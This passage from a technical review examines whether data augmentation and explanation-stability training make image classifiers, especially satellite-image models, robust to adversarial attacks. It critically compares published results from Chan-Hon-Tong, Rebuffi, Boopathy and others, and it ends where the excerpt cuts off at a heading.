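There is fairly good evidence that data augmentation (training on altered images) makes a model more robust when combined with adversarial training, though most of this evidence comes from small photographs, and the one large gain reported for overhead images needs further checks. The evidence that augmentation protects a model without adversarial training is weak.

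### Turning, cutting and mixing images

The simplest augmentations change the image but keep its label. Rotating a square overhead tile in 90-degree steps and mirroring each result gives eight usable versions. Training software also crops tiles at random and shifts their colours or contrast.

Other methods erase part of an image or combine two images. Cutout blanks out a square. MixUp blends two whole images and their labels in the same proportion. CutMix replaces a rectangle in one image with a piece of another and mixes the labels according to the area each image covers.

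CutMix picks the piece at random, so a piece of a highway image may contain only fields. SaliencyMix, a variant from 2020, tries to avoid this:

1. It takes two training images, say a highway and a forest, and draws a random patch size.
2. It computes a saliency map of the highway image, which gives high values to places that stand out from their surroundings.
3. It cuts out a patch around the highest value.
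4. It pastes the patch into the forest image at the same position.
5. It mixes the labels by area. A patch of 32×32 pixels covers a quarter of a 64×64 tile, so the new label is 75% forest and 25% highway.

A general image-processing algorithm, not the classifier, produces the saliency map, so the map is not an explanation map in the sense used here. It also suits some overhead classes better than others. For example, the most striking spot in a pasture may be a lone barn, which would then count as pasture in the mixed label.

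### Why random variation misses the worst case

In the linear forest-and-pasture model described earlier, the worst change moves the score about 111 times as far as a typical random change of the same size. The factor is smaller when the weights differ in magnitude. For example, it is about 34 in the model that has half its weight in a small clearing.

Adding more random copies does not close this gap. The forest patch with a score of 0.5 changes its label only if the score falls by more than 0.5, but random changes of 2/255 typically move the score by 0.009. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random terms, the chance that a random copy changes the label is below 1 in 10⁷⁰⁰, so no training run will include such a copy.

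Training on the random copies also changes the model's weights very little, because the noise raises the loss on this patch by only about 0.00001 on average, compared with about 0.48 for the deliberate attack.

Flips and rotations change pixel values far more than the attack's noise does, but only in seven fixed ways. Suppose the model scores forest by colour alone, with the same three weights for red, green and blue at every pixel. A tile and its seven flipped or rotated versions then get the same score, so training on those versions adds nothing to training on the original, and the attack still lowers the score by 0.96.

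Real networks are not linear, but the available measurements are consistent with the linear case. Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues found that FGSM did more harm than blur or salt-and-pepper noise in all their experiments. *Rethinking Data Augmentation* (Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues, 2024) tested five augmentation methods at increasing rates of use. The newer methods, which their developers had proposed for adversarial robustness, improved robustness only when combined with classical ones such as flips and rotations, and reduced it when used alone.

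### Robustness to noise and sketches

In some papers, "robustness" means something other than resistance to an attacker. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an augmentation method, SS-CA, that uses explanations to decide which parts of an image to hide. It divides a training image into regions and searches for those whose removal pushes the model's prediction towards a competing class, such as from goose to coot. It fills these regions with blurred or averaged content, checks that the model still classifies the image as a goose, and trains on the result with the original label. The model therefore has to learn from the rest of the bird as well.

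On a 100-class set of photographs, SS-CA raised a CLIP model's clean accuracy from 89.50% to 92.74%. It also raised accuracy on artistic renditions from 60.94% to 67.97%, and accuracy under Gaussian noise from 72.76% to 76.72%. These gains are useful, but the tests used unfamiliar styles and random noise rather than noise designed to fool this model, so they do not show whether it would resist a PGD attack.

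The CLIP results also warrant caution because Chen, Chen and colleagues trained only a final linear layer and left the image encoder unchanged. An attack that shifts the encoder's output, as GeoThreat does, would act on the same encoder as before.

### Extra data against adversarial defence

Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues made the most direct comparison on overhead images. They added images from other labelled datasets rather than altered copies of existing images. New images usually carry more information than altered copies, so the experiment probably gives an upper estimate of what augmentation alone might achieve.

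The first part compares three networks. The first, a U-Net, was trained to mark roofs in AIRS, a collection of aerial images, and tested on AIRS and on images of Vaihingen from the ISPRS collection. The second was also trained on two other datasets. The third went through adversarial retraining, which fine-tuned it on FGSM images recomputed at each iteration. The attack was FGSM with a budget of 2/255. The scores are percentages for intersection over union, which is the area that both the network and the correct map mark as roof, divided by the area that either marks.

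| Training | AIRS, clean | AIRS, attacked | Drop | ISPRS, clean | ISPRS, attacked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74 | 63 | 11 | 58 | 44 | 14 |
| Extra data | 85 | 77 | 8 | 80 | 69 | 11 |
| Adversarial retraining | 72 | 68 | 4 | 62 | 54 | 8 |

The network trained with extra data had the highest score under attack, 9 points above the retrained network on AIRS and 15 points above it on ISPRS. Extra data also reduced the drop in score under attack by three points on both test sets, though the score still fell by about 10 points. Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues conclude from this remaining drop that extra data do not protect against attacks, which is a little harsh given the improvement.

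Someone who uses the roof map should choose between models by their scores under attack, because these measure how much of the map is right. Ranking the models by how far their scores drop would favour the worse map, just as it would favour a model that always gives the same answer.

But the retrained network could overtake the network with extra data at larger budgets. On AIRS, the network with extra data lost 4 points for each 1/255 of budget, and the retrained network lost 2. If both kept falling at those rates, they would be level at 6.5/255. On ISPRS, they would be level at 12/255. Real curves are rarely straight, so these figures aren't reliable predictions, but they are a reason to test several budgets. A multi-step attack could also change the ranking, particularly as the retrained network was tested on the kind of attack it had trained on.

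In the second part, on object detection, extra data gave almost no protection. Adversarial retraining would have taken too much computation, so the defence penalised how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the image. The scores are the geometric mean of precision (the share of detections that are real objects) and recall (the share of real objects detected), in per cent. Each cell gives the score on clean images, then the score on attacked images.

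| Network | Training | VEDAI | DFC | ISPRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | Ordinary | 53 → 30 | 66 → 51 | 78 → 66 |
| VGG | Extra data | 62 → 31 | 71 → 49 | 85 → 64 |
| VGG | Penalty | 53 → 36 | 65 → 57 | 80 → 74 |
| ResNet | Ordinary | 39 → 22 | 60 → 24 | 80 → 50 |
| ResNet | Extra data | 57 → 21 | 65 → 26 | 82 → 52 |
| ResNet | Penalty | 43 → 20 | 49 → 29 | 81 → 69 |

Extra data raised the clean score in all six cases, by up to 18 points, but changed the attacked score by at most 2 points in either direction. The penalty raised the attacked score in five of the six cases, by 5 to 19 points. In most cases the penalty does better than extra data on both the drop and the final score, so the choice between these two measures hardly matters here.

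It is unclear why extra data helped under attack in one task but not the other. The reason may be that the roof network improved much more on clean images, by 11 and 22 points, and kept most of that gain under a weak attack.

The comparison leaves out an obvious candidate, which is adversarial retraining on the enlarged dataset. Experiments on photographs suggest that this combination works well.

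### Robust overfitting

If adversarial training continues long enough, accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, test accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5% with perturbations of up to 4/255.

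Data augmentation is a standard way to reduce ordinary overfitting. Rice and colleagues compared two forms of it, Cutout and MixUp, with early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that did best on separate validation images. An 18-layer network's robust accuracy peaked at 53.3% with neither method, 53.3% with Cutout and 53.7% with MixUp. Both methods reduced the later decline, but neither raised the peak by a meaningful amount.

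Real new data was the exception. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs and had an ordinary classifier label them, peak robust accuracy rose to 59.8%. Satellite archives hold far more unlabelled images than labelled ones, so this method is worth testing on satellite-image models.

### When augmentation improves adversarial training

*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) found that data augmentation can improve robustness when combined with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses it as the finished model. The figures below are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under a combination of parts of AutoAttack and another targeted attack.

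| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Random crops | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

CutMix beat random crops by 3 points with averaging, but was no better without it. Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by comparing snapshots of the network from the same training run. With CutMix, total accuracy stayed level, but the snapshots made mistakes on different images. Of 10,000 test images, each of three snapshots misclassified an average of 888 that both of the others got right. Averaging then works rather like a vote among equally good models. With random crops, robust overfitting makes the later snapshots worse, so including them in the average helps less.

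The table also shows that the measured gain from an augmentation depends heavily on the baseline. Without averaging, going from no augmentation to random crops added 11 points, far more than CutMix added later. A paper that compares a new augmentation with adversarial training on unaltered images could therefore credit it with a gain that ordinary cropping would have produced.

MixUp added only 0.91 points. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending images, as MixUp does, destroys fine detail that adversarial training needs, while pasting part of one image into another, as CutMix does, keeps the detail within each piece. If they are right, the choice between the two also matters for overhead classes that differ mainly in texture. The gain from CutMix depends on the network. It raised a small ResNet-18's accuracy under attack by 1.76 points but lowered its clean accuracy by 2.55 points.

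Generated images also add variety. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports gains of 2.48 and 4.07 points from adding images made by a diffusion model.

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, argue that well-chosen augmentation can improve robustness without weight averaging. They re-examined AutoAugment, which applies an automatically chosen series of colour changes, rotations and similar operations. An earlier paper had credited it with a large gain in robustness. Under AutoAttack, a model trained with AutoAugment had an accuracy of 48.71%, compared with 48.21% for one trained with flips, crops and early stopping. PGD had overestimated the augmented model's robustness. Testing augmentation with PGD alone can therefore mislead, and the finished model contains no random step or filter that would make a tester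 suspicious.

The researchers then separated two properties of an augmentation, hardness and diversity. Hardness is a reference model's accuracy under attack on ordinary test images divided by its accuracy under attack on augmented ones. If the model scores 50% on the first and 40% on the second, the hardness is 1.25. Diversity is how much the changes vary in type, position or strength. Moderate hardness improved robustness but usually reduced clean accuracy somewhat, and too much hardness reduced both. More diversity generally improved both.

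The augmentation method IDBH combines a flip, a randomly positioned crop, a colour or shape change, and a random blank area. *AROID* (Li, Qiu and Spratling, 2023) trains a second network to choose the augmentation for each image as training progresses. This network favours changes that make the image easier to attack, with penalties for moving too far from normal images and for using the same few changes repeatedly. The paper compares the methods with ten-step PGD training at 8/255 on a large convolutional network, and reports accuracy under AutoAttack.

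| Augmentation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and random crops | 52.26% | 27.98% |
| Cutout | 52.89% | 27.51% |
| CutMix | 53.38% | 27.49% |
| AutoAugment | 54.60% | 29.08% |
| IDBH | 55.29% | 29.03% |
| AROID | 55.91% | 29.75% |

AROID also reduced robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, measured as the gap between the best and final accuracy under attack, from 5.64 points to 0.91. The gains in the table are modest, at most 3.65 points over flips and crops. They may be slightly too high, because Li, Qiu and Spratling chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the test set, but they did this for every method, so the ranking of methods should be less affected.

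In several papers, variety mattered more than any single operation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) studied datasets in which a few classes have most of the images. Real landscapes are often unbalanced in this way, although EuroSAT and AID are not. The paper tested RandAugment, which picks operations at random from a list, and also tried each operation alone. Only the contrast change improved robustness by itself. Three others clearly reduced it when used alone but helped as part of the full list.

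Augmentation can also produce more variety than a network can learn. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) therefore trains on one copy of each image with simple alterations, which stays close to the original data, and several heavily altered copies. *The Power of Many* (2025) still describes the difference between single and combined augmentations as underexplored.

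### AT-RA and the 21-point gain

The largest reported gain on overhead data, much bigger than any of these, comes from *Towards Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Images* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers added RandAugment to adversarial training and called the result AT-RA. They kept 11 of RandAugment's 14 operations because the other three do not work on hyperspectral data. MixUp, Cutout, CutMix and a related method gave unsatisfactory results, which the researchers attribute to damage to the image's spatial structure.

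The table gives accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-18 on the Pavia University scene, with all attacks at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 97.09 | 91.66 | 84.36 | 75.33 | 72.85 |
| AT-RA | 99.77 | 98.41 | 95.27 | 94.11 | 94.19 |

Accuracy against AutoAttack rose from 72.85% to 94.19%. The improvement of 21.34% stated in the abstract is in percentage points, and the relative increase is 29%. The error rate fell by almost four-fifths, from 27.15% to 5.81%. Training took about eight times as long, roughly half an hour instead of four minutes.

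Part of the gain came from fixing a weakness the baseline already had on clean images, where it labelled 1,097 of 4,729 bare-soil samples as meadows. AT-RA raised clean accuracy on bare soil from 76.80% to 99.47%, and accuracy under attack from 65.57% to 97.44%. This helps users, but a baseline without that weakness would have left less room for improvement. The main text lists no flips or crops in the baseline's training settings. If the baseline used none, some of the 21 points may come from ordinary augmentation, which also brought a gain on CIFAR-10.

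Accuracy was 0.08 points higher under AutoAttack than under 50-step PGD, although AutoAttack should be the harder test. Random starting points could explain such a small difference. But the AutoAugment result is a reason to check for misleading gradients with transfer attacks and larger budgets. The main results include neither.

Zhang and colleagues also tested each operation separately, and only rotation clearly improved robustness. Accuracy under attack rose fairly steadily as they added more types of operation. This matches the findings on photographs and makes it more likely that at least part of the improvement is real.

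Pavia University is also a single scene, so the test samples closely resemble the training samples. A stronger test would give the baseline flips, crops and the same computing time, and then attack both models on a scene that neither had seen in training. (Tasneem and Islam's augmentation results on EuroSAT and AID, covered later, raise similar questions about the baseline.)

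## Training a model to keep its explanations stable

Networks that resist adversarial attacks usually have clearer explanation maps than networks that don't. Several groups have therefore tried the reverse, training a network to have clear or stable maps in the hope that this makes it robust. This works to some extent. The best-known method, which penalises changes in class activation maps, beat adversarial training in its developers' experiments, but those experiments used a weak baseline and a narrow range of attacks.

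### Robust models have clearer maps

A gradient map shows, for each pixel value, how fast the score of the predicted class changes as that value rises. In an ordinary network the map looks like noise, while in a robust one the outlines of the object often appear in it. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, tried to explain this by measuring how closely the map resembles the image:

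alignment = |x · g| / ‖g‖

Here x is the image and g is the gradient map. The dot product x · g is the sum of the products of their matching values, and ‖g‖ is the length of g, the square root of the sum of its squared values.

For a linear model with two classes and no constant term, the alignment equals the size of the smallest change that flips the answer, measured as straight-line distance rather than the largest change to any one pixel. Take an image with two pixel values, 3 and 4. A model with weights 3 and 4 has an alignment of 25/5 = 5, and one with weights 1 and 0 has an alignment of 3. The first model's map looks like the image, and an attacker has to change the image more to fool the first model than the second.

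Real networks follow this rule only on average. Etmann and colleagues trained networks to different levels of robustness by varying the penalty on the size of the loss gradient. On ImageNet photographs, the median alignment rose with the median robustness. But within each of these networks, they found no correlation between an image's alignment and its robustness. An analyst therefore can't conclude from a clear map that an image is hard to attack.

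Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that randomized smoothing also produces clearer gradients, so the effect isn't limited to adversarial training. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) adds that the gradients of robust classifiers resemble the directions a diffusion model follows when it removes noise.

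### Training for clear maps

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested the reverse by teaching one network to imitate another's maps:

1. They trained a network adversarially and computed its gradient map for every training image, averaged over 50 noisy copies of the image.
2. They set the weaker values in each map to zero.
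3. They trained a new network on clean images only, with the loss L(θ, x, y) − λ₁ · cos(g, m) + λ₂ · ‖g‖.

In this loss, g is the new network's gradient map for the correct class and m is the stored map. The cosine is 1 when the two maps are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The last term penalises large gradients, because small changes to the image affect the score less when the gradient is small. The table gives accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10, with a 40-step PGD attack at 8/255.

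| Training | Source of the stored maps | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.00 | 0.01 |
| Penalty on gradient size only | None | 85.41 | 2.51 |
| Map matching | Undefended network | 84.39 | 1.84 |
| Map matching | Robust network, pixels scrambled | 85.70 | 1.87 |
| Map matching | Robust network A | 85.69 | 14.25 |
| Map matching | Robust network B | 78.97 | 18.78 |
| Adversarial training (network A) | None | 90.34 | 25.37 |
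| Adversarial training (network B) | None | 76.04 | 38.40 |

Maps from a robust network made the new networks much more robust, but neither came close to the network it imitated. Scrambled maps and maps from an undefended network gave no more protection than the penalty on gradient size. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that penalty seems to explain most of the gain. At an attack budget of 0.2 of the full range, accuracy was 9.32% for the undefended network, 54.36% with scrambled maps and 66.92% with intact ones.

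The maps may have helped because they were clear or because they passed on what the robust network had learned. Noack and colleagues favour the first explanation, since averaged maps from network A gave 14.25% accuracy and its raw maps gave 8.2%. But an average over 50 noisy copies may also contain more information about the robust network than a single map does. Noack and colleagues don't propose the method as a practical defence, because anyone who uses it must already have a robust network. Their accuracy figures are also slightly too high, because they averaged over three restarts of the attack instead of counting an image as correct only if it survived all three.

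Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, avoided the copying problem by taking their target maps from sources other than a robust classifier. In the simplest version, they trained the network so that its gradient for each class pointed from the training image towards the average image of that class. In the best version, a diffusion model supplied the directions. Training again used no attacked images.

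On CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255, an undefended ResNet-18 scored 0%, one trained with class averages 11.24%, one trained with the diffusion model 23.97%, and an adversarially trained one 37.59%. These results are the best evidence that the link works in both directions, because AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack. They also suggest that good maps alone protect less than adversarial training.

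The ranking was different on STL, which has only 5,000 training photographs. The diffusion method scored 43.53% at 4/255, and adversarial training scored 28.30%. Adversarial training had lowered clean accuracy from 82.60% to 54.90%, so that baseline may have been poorly tuned. The experiment is still worth repeating on overhead images, where small training sets are common.

### From clear maps to stable ones

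A second group of methods doesn't require maps to look like anything in particular. It requires them to stay the same when someone alters the image slightly. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, built such a method on integrated gradients, which explain the difference between two images by adding up gradients along a path from one to the other. The contributions of all pixels add up exactly to the change in the model's output. If the output is the loss, the training objective for one image is

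L(x) + λ · max size( IG(x, x′) )

where x′ is any image within the budget, IG(x, x′) lists each pixel's contribution to the change in loss, and "size" is some measure of how large the contributions are.

The effect of this training depends on how the size of the contributions is measured. If λ is 1 and the size is their plain sum, which equals L(x′) − L(x), the objective becomes L(x) + max[L(x′) − L(x)]. This is the highest loss within the budget, so the method is the same as ordinary adversarial training. A plain sum lets contributions cancel, so pixels that contribute +5, −5 and +0.1 count as only 0.1. If the measure adds up absolute values instead, the same three pixels count as 10.1, and the network has to keep the individual contributions small.

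Chen, Wu and colleagues proved that the two measures lead to the same training objective for a single-layer network. The worst attack on such a network moves every pixel in the harmful direction, so the pixels' effects don't cancel each other. Any advantage of the stricter measure must therefore come from the non-linear behaviour of deeper networks.

The stricter measure makes maps more stable, but it doesn't necessarily improve accuracy under attack. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) compared the method with adversarial training on small images of clothing. With the method, 72.08% of the most important pixels remained the most important after an attack on the map, compared with 46.12% for adversarial training. But accuracy under attack was lower, at 70.26% compared with 73.01%. On traffic signs, it was 77.12% compared with 83.24%. The paper's own improved method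 was also less accurate under attack than adversarial training on both datasets, but by a smaller margin.

The method can fail completely without an adversarial loss. In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a digit classifier this way and attacked it with PGD, using perturbations of up to 0.3 of the full pixel range. Accuracy was 97.0% after one step, 90.5% after ten and 0.5% after 100. An adversarially trained network kept 94.5% after ten steps and 89.0% after 100, so a ten-step test would have made the first network look almost as good. The study used a coarser approximation of integrated gradients than Chen, Wu and colleagues had, which may have weakened the method.

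### Why a successful attack must change the maps

Boopathy and colleagues use class activation maps, which are much cheaper to compute than integrated gradients. Earlier researchers had built attacks that change a model's answer while leaving the map for one class almost intact. Boopathy and colleagues replied that one class is not enough, and measured the explanation discrepancy over two classes, the correct one y and the attacker's class y′:

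D(x, x′) = ½ ( ‖M_y(x) − M_y(x′)‖₁ + ‖M_y′(x) − M_y′(x′)‖₁ )

M_y(x) is the map of class y for image x, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes in all cells of the map. Each map is scaled to add up to its class score, which makes it possible to prove a minimum value for D. Suppose a model gives an image a score of 4 for forest and 1 for pasture, and an attack changes these scores to f and p.

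1. The forest map added up to 4 and now adds up to f, so its values have fallen by 4 − f in total.
2. The absolute changes in the forest map therefore add up to at least 4 − f. They can add up to more, because rises and falls in different cells cancel in the score but not in the absolute changes.
3. By the same argument, the absolute changes in the pasture map add up to at least p − 1.
4. Together, the two maps change by at least (4 − f) + (p − 1) = 3 + (p − f).
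5. The attack has succeeded, so p is at least as large as f. The total is therefore at least 3, and D, which is half the total, is at least 1.5.

In general, a successful attack causes a discrepancy of at least half the original margin:

D(x, x′) ≥ ½ ( f_y(x) − f_y′(x) )

The attacker can lower forest to 2.5 and raise pasture to 2.5, which changes each map by at least 1.5. They can also leave the forest map unchanged and raise pasture from 1 to 4. A check of the forest map alone would then detect no change, although D is still at least 1.5. A larger perturbation budget doesn't lower this minimum, because the proof doesn't depend on ε.

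The bound also describes a defence. If no allowed change to this image can cause a discrepancy of 1.5 or more, no allowed change can switch the model's label from forest to pasture.

### Int and Int2

Both methods add a penalty on discrepancy to the ordinary loss:

L(θ, x, y) + γ · D̃(x, x + δ)

Because the trainer doesn't know which wrong class an attacker will choose, D̃ replaces the map of y′ with the maps of all wrong classes, weighted by the probability the model gives each class on the altered image. Boopathy and colleagues set γ to 0.01 because higher values lowered clean accuracy on digits without improving accuracy under attack.

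| Method | How training chooses the change δ | Image used for the ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Int | PGD raises the discrepancy | Clean |
| Int2 | PGD raises the classification loss | Clean |
| Int-Adv | As for Int | Attacked |
| Int2-Adv | As for Int2 | Attacked |

Int and Int2 never train the network to label attacked images correctly. If they produce robustness, it has to come from the stable maps. The -Adv variants add adversarial training, so their results can't show how much the maps contribute unless the comparison includes good adversarial training without them. (An experiment on EuroSAT and AID, covered later, applies this kind of training to satellite images.)

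### What the bound does not guarantee

The bound is correct, but it protects an image only if the discrepancy stays below half the margin for every change within the budget. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it uses PGD to search for the worst change in a few gradient steps (ten on CIFAR-10) and penalises the discrepancy it finds. If the search finds a discrepancy of 1.2 for the forest image, another allowed change may still cause 1.6. A guarantee would need an upper bound on the worst discrepancy, and PGD gives only a lower one. Training also covers only the training images, and the model may behave differently on a new one.

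The penalty also applies to the discrepancy alone, whereas the bound compares it with the margin. Dividing all of a network's scores by ten divides both the discrepancy and the margin by ten, and every adversarial example still works. A small discrepancy is therefore not by itself a sign of robustness. The ordinary loss discourages shrinking the scores because it rewards high scores for the correct class, and the balance between the loss and the penalty depends on γ.

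A deeper objection is that the proof uses only the sums of the maps, which are the class scores. A useless explanation method could divide each score equally among all cells of the map, whatever the image contains. Its maps would still add up to the scores, so the bound would hold for them too. D would then be the average change in the two scores, and a successful attack on the forest image would still have to raise it to at least 1.5. The proof therefore supports a penalty on score changes equally well.

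A penalty on real maps is stricter because it also counts changes that cancel out. In the river example from the start, swapping the values 6 and −2 left the score at 4, but the absolute changes add up to 16. Preventing such shifts might force the network to keep relying on the same parts of the image, which could make it more robust. It might equally use up the network's capacity on preventing changes that wouldn't alter its answer.

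Boopathy and colleagues' measurements suggest that cancelling changes play a small part. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the median discrepancy was 4.36 and the median lower bound was 3.54, which they present as evidence that the bound is tight. A tight bound also means that the maps changed little more than the minimum implied by the change in scores, so penalties on maps and on scores would have been similar in size.

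The paper doesn't include the obvious experiment, which is to train the same network once with a penalty on maps and once with a penalty on scores, keeping everything else the same. Its closest comparison is with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's output probabilities on clean and attacked images. TRADES scored 17% on CIFAR-10, compared with 27% for Int. This is some evidence that penalising maps helps, although the two methods also differ in how they measure the difference and how heavily they weight it.

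### The failure of logit pairing

Penalizing score changes already had a poor record by 2020. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposed training a network to give similar scores (logits) to a clean image and its attacked version, and claimed state-of-the-art robustness on ImageNet. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) write its objective as the loss on the clean image plus a penalty on the distance between the two sets of scores, with the attacked image chosen to raise the loss. Int2's objective has the same form, with maps in place of scores.

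The developers claimed 27.9% accuracy under a targeted attack at 16/255, compared with 1.5% for adversarial training. Engstrom and colleagues first ran the developers' test with 100 PGD steps instead of 20, and accuracy fell significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, it fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced its intended label 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The developers replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

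Plots of the loss around test images suggest that logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface lower and bumpier near the original image, which slowed the progress of gradient steps. The attack needed more steps than on an undefended network, but at 16/255 both networks fell to roughly 0% accuracy. The title of *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) describes the same problem.

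A network can reduce any penalty of this form either by becoming stable or by making the training attack miss the changes that would do damage. Adversarial training with a weak attack has the same problem, as the networks that learned to resist only FGSM showed. Engstrom and colleagues also note that logit pairing keeps a loss on clean images, while adversarial training computes its loss only on attacked ones. Int and Int2 keep a loss on clean images too. This does not prove that Int and Int2 fail in the same way as logit pairing, but it shows which tests they need to pass.

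### The CIFAR-10 results

Boopathy and colleagues trained every method with a budget of 8/255 and attacked the networks with 200-step PGD. The table gives accuracies in per cent for a narrow Wide ResNet. "Int, one class" penalises changes only in the map of the correct class.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Adversarial training | 72.0 | 48.5 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
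| TRADES | 76.5 | 46.0 | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Int, one class | 68.5 | 36.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Int | 73.5 | 48.5 | 27.0 | 21.0 |
| Int2 | 69.0 | 46.5 | 29.0 | 22.0 |
| Int-Adv | 66.5 | 51.0 | 32.0 | 28.0 |
| Int2-Adv | 68.0 | 48.5 | 33.5 | 28.5 |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, Int beat adversarial training by 10 percentage points and Int2-Adv beat it by 16.5. The one-class version did no better than ordinary training. This fits the argument for using two classes, but it fits the score-based reading equally well, because a penalty on the correct class alone does not stop the wrong class's score from rising.

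The test set had only 200 images, so 17%, 27% and 33.5% mean 34, 54 and 67 correct answers. The margin of error for the difference between two such figures is about 8 points, so the lead over this baseline is unlikely to be due to chance. The sample is too small to rank the four Int variants.

The maps did become more stable. Under attacks at 8/255 designed to change the map but not the answer, the rank correlation between the maps before and after the attack was −0.07 for the undefended network, 0.63 after adversarial training and 0.68 for Int. Adversarial training achieved most of this gain without any penalty on maps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) also finds adversarial training particularly effective at stabilizing maps on CIFAR-10.

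### A weak baseline

Adversarial training usually does much better than 17%. The table compares results at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Training | Attack | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow Wide ResNet (Boopathy and colleagues) | Adversarial training | PGD, 200 steps | 72.0% | 17.0% |
| Narrow Wide ResNet (Boopathy and colleagues) | Int2-Adv | PGD, 200 steps | 68.0% | 33.5% |
| Three-layer network (Boopathy and colleagues) | Adversarial training | PGD, 200 steps | 50.5% | 28.5% |
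| ResNet-18 (Ganz and colleagues) | Adversarial training | AutoAttack | 82.5% | 37.6% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | Adversarial training | PGD, 20 steps | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The best explanation-trained network thus scored lower under PGD than an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 did under AutoAttack, which is usually the harder test. This is partly because the explanation-trained network is narrow, with at most 64 filters per layer. The same architecture reached only 76.5% on clean images even without a defence. Comparing methods on a small network is fair if they all use it, but the results apply only to small networks.

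Network size doesn't explain why adversarial training did better on the even simpler three-layer network, where it scored 28.5%. Int scored lower there, at 21.5% or 23% (two appendix tables label the rows differently). Int2-Adv scored 29.5%, too close to adversarial training to say which is better. So the large lead appears only on the network where adversarial training did unusually badly.

The training schedule may partly explain why the adversarially trained network matched Int at 4/255, where both kept 48.5%, but fell behind at larger budgets. Boopathy and colleagues trained on clean images for 5,000 steps and then raised the budget steadily, reaching 8/255 only at the end, so the network was trained mostly on smaller attacks. Int followed the same schedule, so its lead could mean that stable maps carry over better to attacks larger than those in training. Training longer at the full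 budget would show whether adversarial training catches up.

The same doubt applies to the results on a reduced version of ImageNet, where Int scored 28% at 8/255 and adversarial training scored 7%. Both methods used a training budget of 0.003 of the full range, less than 1/255. Someone who expected attacks of 8/255 would have trained with a larger budget.

### Did the attack work?

Boopathy and colleagues checked for gradient masking by varying the attack's budget and number of steps. Accuracy fell as either increased. For Int on CIFAR-10, it was 62% after one step, 31% after ten, and 27.5% after both 100 and 200. Int did not show the collapse between 20 and 100 steps that exposed logit pairing, which counts in the method's favour.

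In the same tables, however, the undefended network kept 6% accuracy at every budget from 6/255 to 10/255, and extra steps did not lower it. Ganz and colleagues' undefended network fell to 0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. PGD almost certainly missed adversarial examples for the 12 images still classified correctly at 10/255. It may miss more on networks whose training rewarded making PGD fail.

The digit classifiers show a second warning sign. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 gave 89% accuracy against attacks with a budget of 0.3, but 1% at 0.35. Int2-Adv, trained with the same budget, fell from 84% to 65.5% over that range, and then only to 62% at 0.4. Boopathy and colleagues present this as an advantage against strong attacks, and it may be one, but accuracy that levels off far above zero is also a sign of a failed attack. Extending the test to 0.5, where no defence can work, would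 help to distinguish the two explanations.

The published 33.5% comes from a single type of attack, and the paper contains no AutoAttack, gradient-free or transfer test. It does test the three-layer network on distortions such as artificial snow and JPEG-like patterns, where Int and adversarial training gave broadly similar results. The missing tests would be simple to run, because Boopathy and colleagues published their code and a network trained with Int has no added filter or random step, so AutoAttack works on it unchanged.

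## Combining both on satellite images: the EuroSAT and AID experiment

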